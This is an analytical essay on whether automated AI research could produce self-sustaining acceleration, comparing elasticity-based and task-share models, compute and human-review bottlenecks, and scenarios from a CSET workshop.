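A one-off increase in speed is different from progress that keeps speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress self-sustaining if it accelerates with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better AI increases research effort, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

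return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

- **Return to research** is how much efficiency improves when research effort grows, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
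- **The effect of efficiency on capabilities** is about 6.5 when they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capabilities on research effort** is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

To meet the condition, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

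Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI gave no help then and now makes research staff four times as productive, as in Anthropic's poll, the gain is also about 9% per point, compounded.

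At 9%, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by a little under 50%. The next doubling would need twice the effort, so the process slows unless the company adds staff or compute. The product of the three terms is about 0.56.

A loop that can't sustain itself may still have a large effect. If 0.56 is right and stays constant, a 1% increase in research effort from new staff first improves efficiency by 1%. The better AI then adds another 0.56%, the next AI adds 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%, more than double the gain without feedback.

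### How fragile the 15% and 9% are

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and changing one input can reverse the result. They list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, some of which cover only the first stage of training. The table shows the requirement under each estimate, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Required gain in research effort per point | Is 9% enough? |
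|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | No |
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13 to 14% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

Research effort may also be growing faster than the assumed threefold rate, which would raise the requirement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. How much this matters depends on how much of its research budget OpenAI spends on running those agents, which it hasn't published.

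The 9% is probably too high as an average. If uplift is really two, it falls to about 4%. It is also based on the assumption that a gain for staff is an equal gain for research as a whole, although research also depends on compute. But an average over 16 points could hide a faster recent gain. Suppose uplift rose from one to two over the first 12 points, and from two to four over the last four. The recent gain would then be about 19% a point, well above the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing in this way, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

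They also suggest estimating the effect from company budgets, by multiplying the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number that reflects the value of better AI relative to more AI. The published range for that number is 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the required effect of 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and about all of it if the number is 0.15. This seems to make the condition harder to meet than the 9% figure does, but the published range dates from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks.

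*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and gets a result much closer to the boundary. Standard models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and so separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI only does more work per unit of compute, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more of them.

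Tadepalli estimates that the share of research tasks AI can do is growing fast enough for research to accelerate. This estimate depends partly on how far one task can make up for another. If AI did 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 10 times, while Tadepalli's central assumption would cap it at about 370 times. AI's efficiency is growing only slightly faster than acceleration requires. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum is 2.

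Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is the share of results from a chosen range of inputs, not a probability. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for their experiments could prevent an acceleration that it predicts. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. This is also the input that can reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, so better measurements of efficiency inside AI companies would help both models.

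### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not make AI much better at most work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient while improving slowly at other work, such as managing a hospital, perhaps because there is too little data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come sooner than a broad one, and to include other work that a computer can check, such as much of mathematics and coding.

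A narrow acceleration could become a broad one if AI found a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. It is unclear whether narrow research skills would be enough to find such a method, because finding one is the kind of open-ended problem on which AI agents have done worst.

An acceleration could also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress might seem to speed up as AI makes that process 10 times and then 100 times as efficient. But training as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much computing power as before. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on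 that chip.

### Would bottlenecks stop it?

People who expect compute to limit AI research point out that it already does. One researcher Forethought interviewed described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. For example, training a model on people's preferences works with GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

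The opposing argument is that researchers waste much of the compute they have. AI could watch every experiment, stop the hopeless ones early and prevent subtle mistakes, including experiments that answer the wrong question. Suppose that 100 experiments each need the same amount of compute, that 30 are worthless because of mistakes, and that halfway through 40 of the others it is clear that the idea has failed. Avoiding the mistakes and stopping those 40 early would halve the compute needed to learn the same things, so the laboratory could learn twice as much with the compute it has. It could make this gain only once, so AI would have to keep finding savings of this size to prevent compute from limiting progress again.

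Some useful research needs little compute, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools. In the interviews, researchers also said that writing the code is usually the bottleneck for small experiments, so AI could speed those up far more than large ones.

A company can also buy more compute as better AI brings in more revenue. This takes longer than improving software, and local opposition can be an obstacle as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

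Human review is a different kind of bottleneck, because a company can remove it by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. Some of the missing comments may have been unnecessary, or automated reviewers may have made them instead. Still, a forecaster who assumes that research can go no faster than people can check it may overestimate how cautious companies will be.

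### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on these disagreements in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four patterns that participants had in mind:

| Pattern | What happens as AI does more research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and AI overcomes the remaining bottlenecks |
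| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but improvements become too hard to find |
| Amdahl's law | The tasks that AI can't do limit the pace, so people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but keeps creating new work that only people can do |

All four could look alike at first, with AI doing a growing share of research and most researchers reporting that it helps. Participants could also explain away evidence against their view. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software. When AI took over more tasks, people who expected slow progress replied that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the disagreement, and that it may be hard to detect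 or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

This seems right about the data that companies usually publish, such as AI's share of code. Experiments could be more decisive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not currently be the main limit.

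Such an experiment would still reveal little about a company with 100 times as many researchers. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. A company might struggle to tell these results apart. With 100 times as many researchers, output would be about 2 times as high at the lower elasticity and 30 times as high at the higher one. A company would therefore need to test differences much larger than a doubling, and AI labour would help most with those tests.

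### Large effects without replacement

The pace of research could rise a lot before AI can replace researchers, or only a little afterwards. The table combines Amdahl's law with the production function, on the assumption that AI does its share of the researchers' work 100 times as fast as people did, compute stays fixed, and researchers and compute have equal weight.

| AI's share of researchers' work | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
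|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times | 3.0 times | 4.1 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 7.1 times | 16 times |
| 100% | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

In the top right, people still do a tenth of the original work, and research would stop without them, but output has quadrupled. In the bottom left, AI does all the work, but output has only doubled. Taking over the last tenth of the work hardly changes the pace if the elasticity is 0.5, but it provides most of the gain if the elasticity is 2, in which case the date of full replacement matters a great deal.

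Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before AI fully replaces human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough.

Other sciences might speed up much later than AI research. Toner and colleagues report disagreement about whether an AI that could automate AI research would need a lot of new data and practice before it was useful in other fields. In many fields, even the best experts need the result of one experiment to choose the next. If a biology project spends 40% of its time waiting for cells to grow, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. Simulations and robotic laboratories could shorten the wait, but it isn't yet clear which fields they will work in.
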